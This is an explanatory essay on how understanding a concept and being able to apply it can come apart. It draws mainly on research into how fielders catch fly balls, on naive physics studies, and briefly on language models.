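# Intuitive skill and explicit knowledge: why understanding a concept and being able to apply it can come apart

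## What is the difference between understanding something and being able to do it?

Understanding something and being able to do it are two kinds of competence that usually develop together, but a person can have one without the other. Explicit knowledge is knowledge a person can state, such as a definition, a law or a set of instructions. Intuitive skill is the ability to do something well without working it out from stated rules. Philosophers have argued over how the two are related since Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Psychologists study how learning leads from one to the other, and teachers see the gap in students who have memorized a formula but cannot use it.

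A fielder who knows no mechanics may catch almost every ball that comes her way, while a physicist who can calculate the same ball's flight on paper drops it. The physicist's knowledge is explicit. He knows that, ignoring air resistance, a ball that leaves the bat at speed v and at an angle θ above the horizontal comes back down at a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres a second and 45 degrees, the distance is about 92 metres, and the ball is in the air for a little over four seconds. He can also derive the formula and explain how air resistance would change the answer. The fielder makes the catch without being able to do any of this. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, define explicit knowledge as knowledge its possessor can report. Their example of implicit knowledge is someone who runs forward for a catch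 and cannot say how they knew the ball would drop short.

The fielder gets to the ball using what we can call machinery, meaning the processes in a person or system that carry out a task, whether or not that person or system can describe them. Machinery is often specialised. The forum essay *the hidden complexity of thought* argues that a person who catches a ball is in some sense doing calculus, but with mental processes that suit thrown objects and that nobody can apply to other calculus problems. (Calculus may be the wrong word, since fielders seem to steer by how the angle of their gaze rises, without solving any equations.) The physicist also has machinery for algebra, but it doesn't help him catch the ball.

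Psychologists call knowledge that people can state declarative, and knowledge that they exercise in skilled performance procedural. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) adopts this distinction from cognitive science. The term "implicit knowledge" is more disputed. Reed and colleagues recount a 1994 reply by Shanks and St. John to the example of native speakers who follow a grammar they cannot describe. Shanks and St. John argued that the grammar might take the form of connection strengths in a neural network, and that since nobody can report a connection strength, the speakers' inability to describe the grammar is not evidence of unconscious knowledge.

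In *Sporting knowledge*, Crease argues that athletes and physicists have two separate kinds of expertise, not implicit and explicit versions of the same one. An athlete knows what her own body can do in the world, which nobody learns without first-person experience, while a physicist knows how abstract bodies move in abstract space and time. Crease therefore objects to saying that the fielder knows the physicist's equations without knowing that she knows them. He points to Kenneth Laws, a physicist who has written books on the physics of dance and who denies that his research gives dancers a "how to".

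Crease seems to be right about catching, since the angle of the fielder's gaze does not appear in the range formula. His account fits grammar less well. A rule of English word order concerns the same sentences that a native speaker judges by ear, and it describes fairly accurately what the speaker does. So whether the statement and the skill are about the same thing is worth checking for each concept.

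### Stating, applying on request, applying unprompted

When people say that someone understands a concept, they may mean that she can state it, that she can apply it to a new case when asked, or that she applies it unprompted and in time. A person can do some of these things without being able to do the others.

People can state a grammar rule without being able to apply it reliably. English has a preferred order for adjectives, with opinion before age and age before colour, so "a lovely old green coat" sounds right and "a green old lovely coat" does not. A learner who has memorised this order can recite it whenever a teacher asks, but may still put adjectives in the wrong order ten minutes later.

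Suppose a cook knows that simmering a sauce uncovered thickens it by driving off water. A friend asks her how to fix a thin lentil soup, which she has never made, in a kitchen with no flour or cream. If she suggests simmering it with the lid off, she has gone beyond reciting the concept and applied it on request. But she had help, because her friend had already identified the problem as thickness and she could take as long as she liked to answer. In everyday speech, people often say someone knows how to do something even if they can do less than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, "Mary knows how to make pasta" can be true when Mary knows one recipe.

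A driver changing lanes has to notice, without being asked, that this is a moment to check the blind spot, and has to do it within a second or two, because a glance is useless once the car has moved over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Waights Hickman includes something like this in her definition of knowing how. She requires a disposition to attend to the features of a situation that one's knowledge bears on, and a disposition to adjust one's use of that knowledge accordingly. This may be too demanding as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "knowing how", but it describes well what the driver needs. The cook could do without it because she already had the question in front of her.

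In a classroom, students often learn to state a concept first and to use it unprompted last, if at all. Outside the classroom, the order can be reversed. Native speakers put adjectives in the right order in conversation, without prompting, years before anyone tells them there is an order, and many are never told. A good result at one level is therefore weak evidence about another unless we know how the person learned. Exams tend to hide this. A problem at the end of a chapter on momentum tests whether students can use the concept, but not whether they would use it unprompted, because they already know from the chapter which concept applies.

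Skill also comes in degrees. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) describes a scheme by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd that grades a skilled person by how often she succeeds, how many of the field's goals she can achieve, and how varied the circumstances are in which she keeps succeeding. A fielder who catches nine balls in ten on a still day and four in ten in a wind has a real skill with a limited range. Likewise, whether someone can apply a concept often has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies the cases.

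### The gap runs both ways

The more familiar case is knowing a correct statement about how to do something without being able to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this true statement, so she knows a correct answer to the question of how she could swim, but she still can't swim. A better explanation might not change that. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* describes an experienced cyclist, Destin, who expected to ride an altered bicycle by understanding its mechanics and consciously adjusting his movements. He failed completely, and learned to balance on it only after considerable practice.

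Being able to do something without being able to explain it is at least as common as the reverse, though people notice it less because nothing goes wrong. A contributor to the forum discussion *Being a teacher* had always put English adjectives in the right order without thinking, and was shocked to learn as an adult that there are rules for it. Skilled people may also be wrong about what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Brownstein and Michaelson, gives the example of ball players, who believe that their eyes follow the ball the whole way when their gaze actually jumps ahead of it.

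Skilled people can still report some of what they notice. Crease retells a story about the basketball player Bill Bradley, who missed six shots in a row in an unfamiliar gymnasium, stopped, seemed to make a mental adjustment, and began to score. He told the writer John McPhee that the basket was about an inch and a half low. McPhee measured it weeks later and found it one and one-eighth inches low. Bradley could estimate how low the basket was, but this does not show that he could have explained how he detected it. When skilled people cannot explain something about their performance, it is usually the process behind it.

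Some cases fall in between. A boxer who can say only "this is the way I fight against a southpaw" while showing the moves has said something true, and some philosophers count that as putting his knowledge into words. But someone who heard the words without seeing the moves would learn nothing from them. Explaining is also a separate skill, so a person may box well and explain badly, just as someone may play the piano but be unable to sing. A poor explanation is therefore only modest evidence that the person lacks the concept.

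### Why someone who can state a concept may fail to apply it

Suppose the physicist drops the ball. The spectators see the same thing whatever the cause, and there are several possible causes.

A person who understands an action may lack the processes needed to perform it. According to Conway-Smith, explicit knowledge lets a person describe the conditions for success and the strategies that lead to it, but does not necessarily produce the action. A tennis player can learn from a coach how a serve should go and still need a different sort of knowledge to hit one with timing and precision. Similarly, a degree in mechanics does not build the processes that turn the sight of a ball into a run at the right speed.

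A person may know a method that would work but have too little time or memory to use it. Anyone who has a ball's launch speed and angle can use a formula to calculate where it will land, but the calculation takes a minute and the ball is in the air for four seconds. Almost everyone has this problem early in learning, because they have to recall each fact or rule slowly and with effort. Conway-Smith gives the example of a new driver who struggles to remember the steps for changing lanes. The driver could write the steps down at home but forgets them in traffic.

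A person may also fail to notice that what he knows applies. This is unlikely on a playing field, where a ball in the air is obviously a projectile, but in schools and workplaces it may be the most common reason people fail to use what they know. Psychologists call knowledge "inert" when it seems to be available but the person doesn't use it. Effectiviology's *Inert Knowledge* quotes a passage in which Stark and colleagues describe learners who memorise formulae and choose among them by the surface features of a task. These learners do badly when the surface features change, even though the underlying structure is the same and the formula they know would have worked.

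Finally, he may have a competing aim, as when he sees a teammate running for the same ball and pulls up to avoid a collision. Similarly, a driver who is late for a train can state the speed limit, knows that it applies on this road, and is able to slow down, but speeds anyway, so a lesson about speed limits would not change what the driver does.

The German review *Träges Wissen* (1996), whose title means "inert knowledge", sorts the explanations in the psychological literature along partly similar lines. Some researchers hold that people have the knowledge but fail to apply it because of a failure to control their own thinking. Others hold that the knowledge itself is at fault because it is not in a form the person can apply. A more radical group holds that knowledge is bound to the situation in which someone acquired it. If so, the physicist knows how to solve projectile problems on paper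 but has no general knowledge of projectiles that he could use at the ground. The strong version of this view has difficulty explaining cases in which a hint alone restores performance, because the person evidently had the knowledge in the new situation.

Hints and changes in conditions can help identify why someone failed. If the physicist catches the ball once someone shouts "run back", he had not noticed something. If he succeeds with a slower ball, he was short of time. If he catches well when no teammate is near, he had been avoiding a collision. If only weeks of practice help, he most likely lacked the underlying skill and practice built it. These inferences are uncertain, because a hint can also spare a person the effort of remembering, and one dropped ball can have two causes. But a single failure, without such variations, provides very little evidence about its cause.

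### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that its developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain that the model processes a vast number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections whenever it makes mistakes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or tasks. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and it can help in roughly the way that scratch paper helps a person. People put their explicit knowledge into text, so a model that has processed thousands of definitions of a concept may reproduce a good one even if it can't apply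 the concept. When a person defines a concept correctly, listeners tend to assume that the person has some ability to use it, since people mostly pick up definitions in the course of using them. That assumption may not hold for a model. But people also write down worked solutions, computer programs and accounts of what went wrong with a recipe, and a network that becomes good at predicting the next line of a worked solution may well have acquired some means of solving the problem. Knowing that a model was trained on text therefore doesn't settle whether it can apply the concepts it defines. These systems also perform unevenly, which gives some reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues called their capabilities "jagged" in February 2026 because the systems did very well on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks. The psychologists' distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge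 also needs care when applied to models. *TTSE* (2026), a design for systems that learn from their own experience, stores the two kinds of knowledge separately but does not claim that the underlying language models contain any identifiable structure that matches the division.

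## How does a fielder catch a ball without solving the equations of motion?

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins remarked that a man who throws a ball up and catches it behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Dawkins supposed that something equivalent to the mathematics happens subconsciously. It might, but a catcher could also reach the ball without ever working out where it will land. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, wrote that there was still no generally accepted model of how people catch a ball.

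If we ignore the air, the equations for a ball in flight are short. The ball keeps its horizontal speed, and gravity takes g off its upward speed every second. The solution gives the ball's position t seconds after it leaves the bat:

x = vx·t

y = vy·t − gt²/2

Here x is the distance from the batter, y is the height above the point where the bat met the ball, and vx and vy are the horizontal and upward speeds at which the ball left the bat. The ball returns to its starting height at time T = 2vy/g, after travelling a horizontal distance of vx·T. If both speeds are 20 metres per second and we round g to 10 metres per second squared, the ball stays up for 4 seconds and lands 80 metres from the batter.

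To use this solution, a fielder would have to know how far she is from the batter and accurately measure both speeds (or, equivalently, the ball's total speed and launch angle). The distance the ball travels grows with the square of its launch speed, so if she overestimates that speed by 5 per cent, she will wait for the ball 8 metres too far out.

Trajectory prediction means estimating where and when the ball will land and going there. According to *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, Saxberg suggested that outfielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle and use them in an internal simulation of its flight. Such a simulation is an internal model, a representation that a person or system can run forward to predict what will happen.

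A fielder starts running with very little information about where the ball will land. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, calculated the paths of three balls that leave at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at 22.3, 24.0 and 25.7 metres a second. One lands five metres in front of him, one where he stands and one five metres behind him. Their paths are almost the same for the first 840 milliseconds, yet by then the fielders in the study had set off in the right direction on 74 per cent of catches.

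Air resistance makes the calculation harder still. The range formula predicts that the middle ball will land after almost 59 metres, but air resistance shortens that to 45. A physicist who relied on the formula would wait about 14 metres too far back, unless he also knew how strongly the air slows that particular ball. McLeod and Dienes cite an estimate that air resistance can cut the distance a well-hit baseball travels by up to 40 per cent.

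### What the fielder can see

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder can see something that depends directly on whether she is in the right place. Suppose that she stands exactly where the ball will land, with her eyes at the height from which it was hit. At time t the ball still has a horizontal distance of vx·(T − t) to travel before it reaches her. Since vy = gT/2, we can rewrite its height as

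y = gTt/2 − gt²/2 = (g/2)·t·(T − t)

The elevation angle, α, is the angle between the horizontal and her line of sight to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her:

tan α = (g/2)·t·(T − t) / (vx·(T − t)) = gt/(2vx)

The time remaining, T − t, cancels, leaving an expression proportional to t. For a fielder at the landing point, the tangent therefore rises steadily, by 10/40, or 0.25, a second in our example. For a fielder anywhere else in the line of flight, T − t doesn't cancel, and the tangent rises at an increasing or decreasing rate.

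| Fielder | tan α at 1 s | at 2 s | at 3 s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | The ball comes down to her |
| Stands at 70 m | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | The ball passes over her |
| Stands at 90 m | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | The ball falls short |
| Starts at 90 m, runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 | She and the ball reach 80 m together |

The fielder can't tell from a single look at the ball whether she is in the right place to catch it. Here, a tangent of 0.30 after one second means she is in the wrong place, but the same tangent would be right for a fielder waiting under a slower ball. She has to see how the tangent changes, which she can do without knowing the ball's speed or her distance from the batter.

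The last row of the table matters most for catching, because fielders rarely start in the right place. A fielder who runs towards the batter at 2.5 metres a second sees the ball approach at 22.5 metres a second instead of 20, as if she were standing still and a slightly faster ball were coming down on her head. The same derivation therefore applies with 22.5, and the tangent rises by 10/45, or about 0.22, a second. A fielder who starts at 70 metres and backs away at 2.5 metres a second also sees a steady rise, of about 0.29 a second. The rate differs from run to run, but she does not need to know it in advance.

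This suggests that a fielder should run so that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate, a strategy researchers call optical acceleration cancellation. If the tangent is rising faster and faster, the ball will go over her head, so she should move back, or slow down if she is already running in. If the rise is slowing down, the ball will drop in front of her, so she should come in faster.

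The tangent has a simple visual meaning. If the fielder looks at the ball through an upright pane of glass a fixed distance in front of her, the height of the ball's image on the glass is proportional to the tangent, so when she is on course the image climbs at a steady speed. The angle itself rises a little less each second. For the fielder at 80 metres, it goes from 14 degrees to 27 to 37.

A popular version of the rule leaves out the steady rise. Belousov and colleagues quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer as saying that the fielder fixes her gaze on the ball and adjusts her running to keep the angle of gaze constant. In principle this also brings her and the ball together, but it can require an absurd run. If the fielder at 80 metres is already in the right place and holds her angle constant from the ball's highest point, after 2 seconds, she has to back away 10 metres in the next second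 and run the same 10 metres forward in the last one, at roughly the average speed of an Olympic 100-metre final.

### Real balls and real fielders

Chapman's proof depends on the ball following a parabola, the curve that the two equations describe, and real balls don't follow one. The running rule survives this better than the proof does. The tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero. If the tangent has been rising steadily and is still well above zero, the distance must have shrunk to zero as well, which means that the ball has arrived at her face. This holds whatever the air has done to the ball's path, provided that she can run fast enough to keep the rise steady. (A constant rate is sufficient for this but not necessary. Any run that keeps the tangent positive and finite until the end would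 do.)

To see whether fielders run this way, McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, most of them cricketers. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each man at unpredictable speeds, so that they landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind him. The researchers measured each man's position from the video, calculated the ball's position, and used the two to work out the ball's elevation angle throughout the run.

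A typical fielder waited for about half a second, sped up until the tangent of his angle of gaze to the ball was rising at a constant rate, and then adjusted his speed to keep it that way. In a sample of 42 successful catches, the rise departed reliably from a constant rate in only three. The departures were also small in practice. For each run they plotted from one fielder, the researchers calculated what he would have seen if he had missed the ball by two metres, and what he actually saw stayed within those limits.

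The filmed fielders changed speed as they ran, whereas Chapman had imagined a fielder who finds the right speed and holds it. They accelerated all the way on long runs, levelled off on medium ones, and sped up and then slowed down on short ones. The tangent rose steadily in all of these runs, which is a good reason to think that the tangent, or something closely tied to it, was guiding the fielders.

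The fielders were also still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to run. If a fielder knew where the ball would land, he could run there and wait. In a second experiment, the machine fired balls at a steeper angle, 64 degrees, so they landed about as far away but took longer to get there. The fielder used the extra time to run more slowly. McLeod and Dienes call this pointlessly risky for someone who knows where to go, and take it as evidence that the fielder doesn't know where the ball will land.

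That inference is weaker than it looks. A fielder who has estimated where and when the ball will land might pace himself to arrive with it, perhaps because he doesn't fully trust his estimate and wants to keep watching. The filmed runs are strong evidence against the idea that fielders dash to a known spot and wait, but they don't rule out this more careful kind of prediction.

Even professionals have trouble with pop-ups, which are balls hit almost straight up. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) puts their number at nearly five in an average major-league game. Infielders get plenty of practice at catching them, yet never seem to become as good with very high pop-ups as outfielders are with high fly balls. The paper suggests that the technique itself may limit them. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) report that fielders keep cancelling optical acceleration even under pop-ups, whose paths can be very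 different from parabolas. A habit that works for ordinary fly balls may therefore lead players along an awkward route to a pop-up, and more practice at the same habit wouldn't correct that.

### Balls hit to one side

So far the ball has come straight at the fielder. When it flies to one side, she also has to control her sideways movement, and there are two main proposals for how she does this. One, called generalized optical acceleration cancellation, keeps optical acceleration cancellation for running in and out and adds a second rule for running sideways, such as keeping the horizontal direction to the ball at a constant angle.

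The rival linear optical trajectory account, which McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser published in 1995, uses a single rule for both. The fielder runs so that the ball's image travels along a straight line, which means she keeps the ratio tan α / tan β constant, where β is the horizontal angle between the ball and the place it was hit from. Belousov and colleagues explain that the account appealed to its supporters partly because they found it implausible that a fielder controls the two angles separately.

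Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball*, discuss two objections to the rule that a fielder should keep the ball's image moving in a straight line. First, the image can also follow a straight line on runs that end in a miss, so keeping it straight doesn't guarantee a catch. Second, when the ball comes straight at the fielder, its image moves only up and down, so every run produces a straight line and the rule gives her no guidance. The second objection seems decisive for such balls, but it doesn't show how she runs for other balls, and the two accounts predict much the same runs on an ordinary fly ball.

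### Does the fielder predict where the ball will land?

If a fielder could tell from the first second of flight where the ball was going, she could look away and run. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a ball hit deep into centre field, ran, and caught it over his shoulder. Some researchers have taken this famous catch as a sign that all good outfielders can do the same.

In the 2014 study, Postma and colleagues tested whether people normally look away. Ten women with experience of ball sports wore a mobile eye tracker and ran to catch tennis balls, some of which were out of reach. The eye tracker gave usable data for eight of them. On the balls they caught, they looked at the ball 95.5 per cent of the time, even when running close to full speed. This fits continuous guidance better than early prediction, because someone who had already worked out the landing place would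 not need to keep watching. It does not rule prediction out, since she might still watch the ball to check her prediction or to time her hand movements.

A sharper test is to change the ball's course after the fielder has started running. This is hard to do with a real ball, so Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) used a simulated one in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*. According to Brown University, where they did the work, eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a room 40 feet square. The computer could send the ball along a physically impossible path, and the researchers recorded how each player's head and glove moved. On ordinary flights, trajectory prediction, the linear optical trajectory and optical acceleration cancellation all lead to successful catches by similar routes. On the impossible flights, the three strategies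 lead to different routes, and the players moved forward or back in the way that cancels optical acceleration.

William Warren, the senior author, concluded that fielders don't have to do heavy computation to predict the landing point. The experiment does give good evidence that fielders don't predict once, early in the flight, and then run to the predicted spot, since they would have carried on towards the wrong place. But a fielder who keeps revising her prediction would also change course when the ball does, as would one who only watches the tangent. To distinguish these two, an experimenter needs to change something that matters to a prediction while leaving the ball on a natural-looking path.

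Gravity is a good candidate. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of a fielder who keeps predicting, and the way it works is instructive because it never needs the launch speed as a separate measurement. Someone who knows how big a ball is can tell how far away it is from how big it looks. A football 22 centimetres across, seen from 40 metres, spans an angle of 0.0055 radians, about a third of a degree. Multiplying the distance by the rate at which the elevation angle first rises gives the upward speed. On a typical flight in their experiment that rate would be about 0.43 radians a second, so the ball is going up at about 17 metres a second. From there T = 2vy/g gives a flight of 3.5 seconds. In one line, with s for the ball's true size, θ for the angle it spans and α̇ for the rate at which the elevation angle rises:

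T = 2sα̇/(gθ)

Similar formulas give the distance still to go, forwards and sideways. The model fielder then aims for a speed equal to the distance left divided by the time left, and updates the estimates and her target speed as she moves. She would run more slowly for a ball that stays up longer, as the cricketers did.

Because the formula includes gravity, the model predicts that a person who assumes the wrong value for gravity will misjudge the flight time. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger, a ball has to leave the ground 10 per cent faster to stay up for 3.5 seconds. A person who assumes ordinary gravity will expect that ball to stay up for 3.85 seconds and move accordingly. Optical acceleration cancellation doesn't use an assumed value for gravity, so a fielder who relies on it can't make this mistake.

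The experimenters tested 12 people in virtual reality and analysed data from 11. Each person saw 900 ball flights that ended three metres from their starting point, under gravity that was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants headed for where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height.

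When balls landed in front of participants, stronger gravity made their running paths more curved, as the predictive model implied. A simulated fielder using generalized optical acceleration cancellation took less curved paths instead, and adding adjustable parameters to the simulation didn't fix the mismatch. When gravity was stronger, participants also overestimated how long the ball would take to arrive.

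The best-fitting model gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 19 per cent and the simulated gravity the rest. Participants could in principle have picked up the simulated gravity from what they saw. With those weights, a person would misjudge a 3.5-second flight under stronger gravity by only about 0.06 seconds, so the evidence consists of fairly subtle differences in the shape of a short run. Both models matched the participants' speeds well, with the predictive model accounting for about 98 per cent of the variation and its rival for 94 to 96 per cent. The predictive model also failed to reproduce the effect of gravity on sideways movement.

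The set-up also differed considerably from a ball game. Three metres is a few steps, the simulated balls met no air resistance, and nobody caught anything or found out how close they had come. The results make it hard to maintain that people use optical acceleration cancellation alone, at least in the form that Aguado and López-Moliner simulated, but they don't establish that an outfielder running 20 metres for a real ball uses the model's formulas. Even if she did, these combine a few visual quantities with two constants, and the researchers lean towards the view that a person could behave in line with the formulas without storing a value for gravity.

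They also argue that their results don't conflict with those of Fink and colleagues, because under ordinary gravity the two theories predict nearly identical runs. This is plausible for ordinary flights but less clear for balls that change course in mid-air, since the formulas are based on a parabolic path. Testing both models on those balls would be useful.

### Knowing when a ball is out of reach

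Fielders also give up on some balls, and optical acceleration cancellation has difficulty explaining how they know when to. A ball one metre above eye level and one metre away is at 45 degrees, and so is a ball ten metres up and ten metres away. The angle doesn't show how far away the ball is, so a fielder who has only the angle and its changes can tell that she needs to run faster but not how much faster. She could conclude that a ball was out of reach only if she was already running as fast as she could and the tangent of the angle was still not rising at a constant rate.

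Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tested this with six people who had played ball sports for at least 11 years. A machine fired 96 tennis balls at each of them, some beyond their reach, and they had to call "no" as soon as they realised they couldn't get there. In the 218 calls analysed, the participants took an average of 1.42 seconds to decide. They were running at 46 per cent of their top speed on average when they called, and some were standing still. They had exceeded 90 per cent of their top speed before calling in only two cases.

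So people must have some other source of information about whether they can reach a ball. It might be a rough prediction of the landing place or a visual cue that nobody has yet identified, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these. It also doesn't show how people steer once they have decided to go. A fielder could use one kind of information to judge that a ball is within reach and then use the tangent to guide the run.

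The evidence also has a weakness, because the researchers assumed that the "no" calls were accurate enough. Participants never called "no" and then caught the ball, but someone who has just said she can't reach a ball has little reason to keep running, so some of the abandoned balls may have been catchable.

### A catcher that predicts and looks as if it doesn't

In all the experiments on running, researchers record how people move and infer from that what is going on inside them. Belousov and colleagues use a simulation to show how risky that inference can be.

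They built a simulated catcher with noisy vision, a delayed reaction and a top speed taken from Usain Bolt's sprint data. It sees the ball most clearly when looking straight at it, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At every moment, it uses an internal model of the ball's flight to plan the rest of its run. The plan minimises a total made up of the distance by which the catcher expects to miss the ball, its uncertainty about where the ball is, and the effort of running. The catcher carries out the first step of the plan, looks again, and makes a new plan. This is a problem of optimal control, the engineering term for finding the sequence of actions that minimises such a total.

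When the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point, the tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, and the ball's image followed a straight line, about as precisely as in the experiments with people. The steady rise means that the catcher's run cancelled optical acceleration, though nobody had programmed it to do this or to keep the image on a straight line.

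The simulated catcher used an internal model at every step, but a psychologist who measured only the angles would have concluded that it was following a simple visual rule. The steady rise of the tangent is therefore weaker evidence of how a fielder catches a ball than it first seems. It shows that the fielder is running well while keeping the ball in view, which may be done either by following the rule or by constantly predicting the ball's path. A simulation can't show which of these a human fielder does.

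Neither rule explains the catch when the catcher can't keep watching the ball. The simulated catcher sometimes faced a ball that flew too far over its head to reach by running backwards or sideways. It then turned away, sprinted, and looked round again near the landing point, much as Mays did. During such a run the tangent no longer rises steadily and the image no longer follows a straight line, so the catcher has to rely on its internal model while it isn't looking.

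How much the catcher relied on prediction depended on how reliable its predictions were and how long its reaction time was compared with the ball's flight. An outfielder has about 3 seconds and a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, so she has time to watch the ball and adjust. The catcher who crouches behind the batter has only a fraction of a second. By the time he has reacted to what he sees, the ball has almost reached him, so he has to move his glove to where he expects it. On this account, the same person may predict or react depending on the ball, so it was probably a mistake to ask which of the two people do.

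In a related result, *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives mathematically the best way to pursue a target that moves at constant velocity. The best strategy lies on a scale from heading straight for the predicted meeting point to chasing the target's current position. Where it lies depends on how much the pursuer gains from being close to the target along the way and how much later rewards count. A ball in flight doesn't move at constant velocity, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

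### Machines that use the equations

A machine can catch a ball by solving the equations at the start of this section. Suppose a pair of cameras finds the ball 2.00 metres out and 1.95 metres up after a tenth of a second, and 4.00 metres out and 3.80 metres up after two tenths. The horizontal speed is 20 metres a second. The average upward speed between the two readings is 18.5 metres a second, and adding back the 1.5 that gravity had removed by the midpoint gives an upward launch speed of 20. Two tenths of a second into the flight, the computer can calculate that the ball will land 80 metres away, 4 seconds after it was hit.

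The calculation is easy, but its accuracy depends on the readings. If the cameras place the second reading one centimetre too high, the predicted landing point moves by 40 centimetres. A machine that takes a hundred readings a second can average out much of this error, include air resistance in its equations, and recalculate after every reading. Belousov and colleagues note that people have noisier senses and slower reactions than robots, so people are badly equipped for this approach.

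The German Aerospace Center's humanoid robot Rollin' Justin catches balls thrown to it by explicitly predicting their paths. Cameras track the ball, software predicts where it will go, and a planner chooses a point the hand can reach in time and moves the arm there. The throws are short and indoors, so prediction errors have little time to grow and there is no wind. On a long hit outdoors, a gust three seconds into the flight would spoil even an accurate prediction made in the first second, so a robot would have to keep watching the ball and correcting its run.

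## Do people who handle moving objects well understand how they move?

Many people who catch and throw without trouble give wrong answers when asked to draw or explain how an object will move. In a 1981 study, the psychologists Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green showed college students diagrams of a ball swinging on a string and asked them to draw the path the ball would take if the string were cut at various points in the swing. Donley and Ashcraft (1992) report in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* that 75 per cent of the students got it wrong.

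The right answer depends on how the ball is moving at the moment of the cut. At either end of the swing, it has stopped for an instant, so it drops straight down. At the bottom, it is moving horizontally and keeps that speed as it falls, so it follows a parabola, like a ball that rolls off a table.

People make similar mistakes on other problems. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, cite earlier studies in which 51 per cent of people predicted that a ball shot out of a coiled tube would keep curving, and 36 per cent predicted that a ball dropped from a moving aeroplane would fall straight down. In fact the first ball goes straight and the second keeps moving forward as it falls.

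McCloskey (1983) argued in *Naive Theories of Motion* that people develop a theory of motion from experience that resembles one from before Newton. In this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving and gradually fades. A ball cut from a string would continue along its arc until the impetus ran out, and then drop. In Newton's mechanics, a moving object needs no force to keep it moving, and it changes speed or direction only when an outside force acts on it.

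McCloskey asked 13 people to think aloud as they solved such problems, and judged that 11 of them held the impetus theory. The sample was small, and the drawings are weaker evidence than the interviews that people hold this theory. *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, reports that only 11 per cent of the participants in the 1981 study drew a ball that carried on along its arc and then dropped.

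Cooke and Breedin gave 60 people several versions of the same problems. Some people drew the path and others chose it from four alternatives, while some saw a moving display and others a still one. These details affected both the paths and the explanations, although they shouldn't matter to someone applying a general theory. Cooke and Breedin concluded that people put their answers together on the spot from whatever the problem brings to mind. If so, people who are asked why the ball curves may make up a theory only when they hear the question. *Are Conceptions Of Motion Based On A Naive Theory Or On Prototypes?* reports similar evidence from interviews, in which people solving motion problems felt that they were acting out the situation in their heads, not deducing the answer from a theory.

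### The same people catch, release and draw

None of this shows whether people who draw the wrong path would also reach for the ball in the wrong place. To find out, Smith, Battaglia and Vul gave the same people three tasks that all depended on where a ball goes after someone cuts it from a pendulum. They recruited 35 students at the University of California, San Diego, and analysed the results of 32, excluding three who often seemed to respond at random.

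In the catching task, the students watched a ball swing from a cord on a computer screen. A picture of a knife showed where the cord would be cut, and they used the mouse to slide a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still, and the students clicked to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into it. Each task had 48 different arrangements, and the students did each arrangement five times. Afterwards, they drew the ball's path on each of four paper diagrams based on those from 1981.

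The pendulum on the screen took 2.5 seconds to swing there and back, as a real one about 1.5 metres long would. It swung out to 35 degrees, so a real ball would pass the bottom at about 2.3 metres a second. If released there, the ball would take a little under half a second to fall a metre, and would travel about a metre sideways in that time. A student who believed that it dropped straight down would therefore put the bucket about a metre from where the ball would land.

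Someone who has the laws of physics right can still misjudge the ball's speed or click too late, so counting successful catches would not show whether the students were using accurate physics. The researchers instead modeled a person who applies the right laws to uncertain information. The model used the equations of motion that give the path of a fly ball. It included uncertainty about how far behind the screen the pendulum hung, and its errors grew with the distance the ball fell. The researchers compared it with four other models, in which the ball left in a straight line at some angle, flew outward along the line of the cord, dropped straight down, or followed the impetus theory.

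The students' average choices closely matched the accurate model's, with correlations of 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. Most persuasively, the model also made much the same mistakes as the students in each task. When catching, students tended to put the bucket too near the centre of the screen, and when releasing, they often sent the ball past the bucket. One would expect these shared errors if the students used roughly the right laws but had imperfect information.

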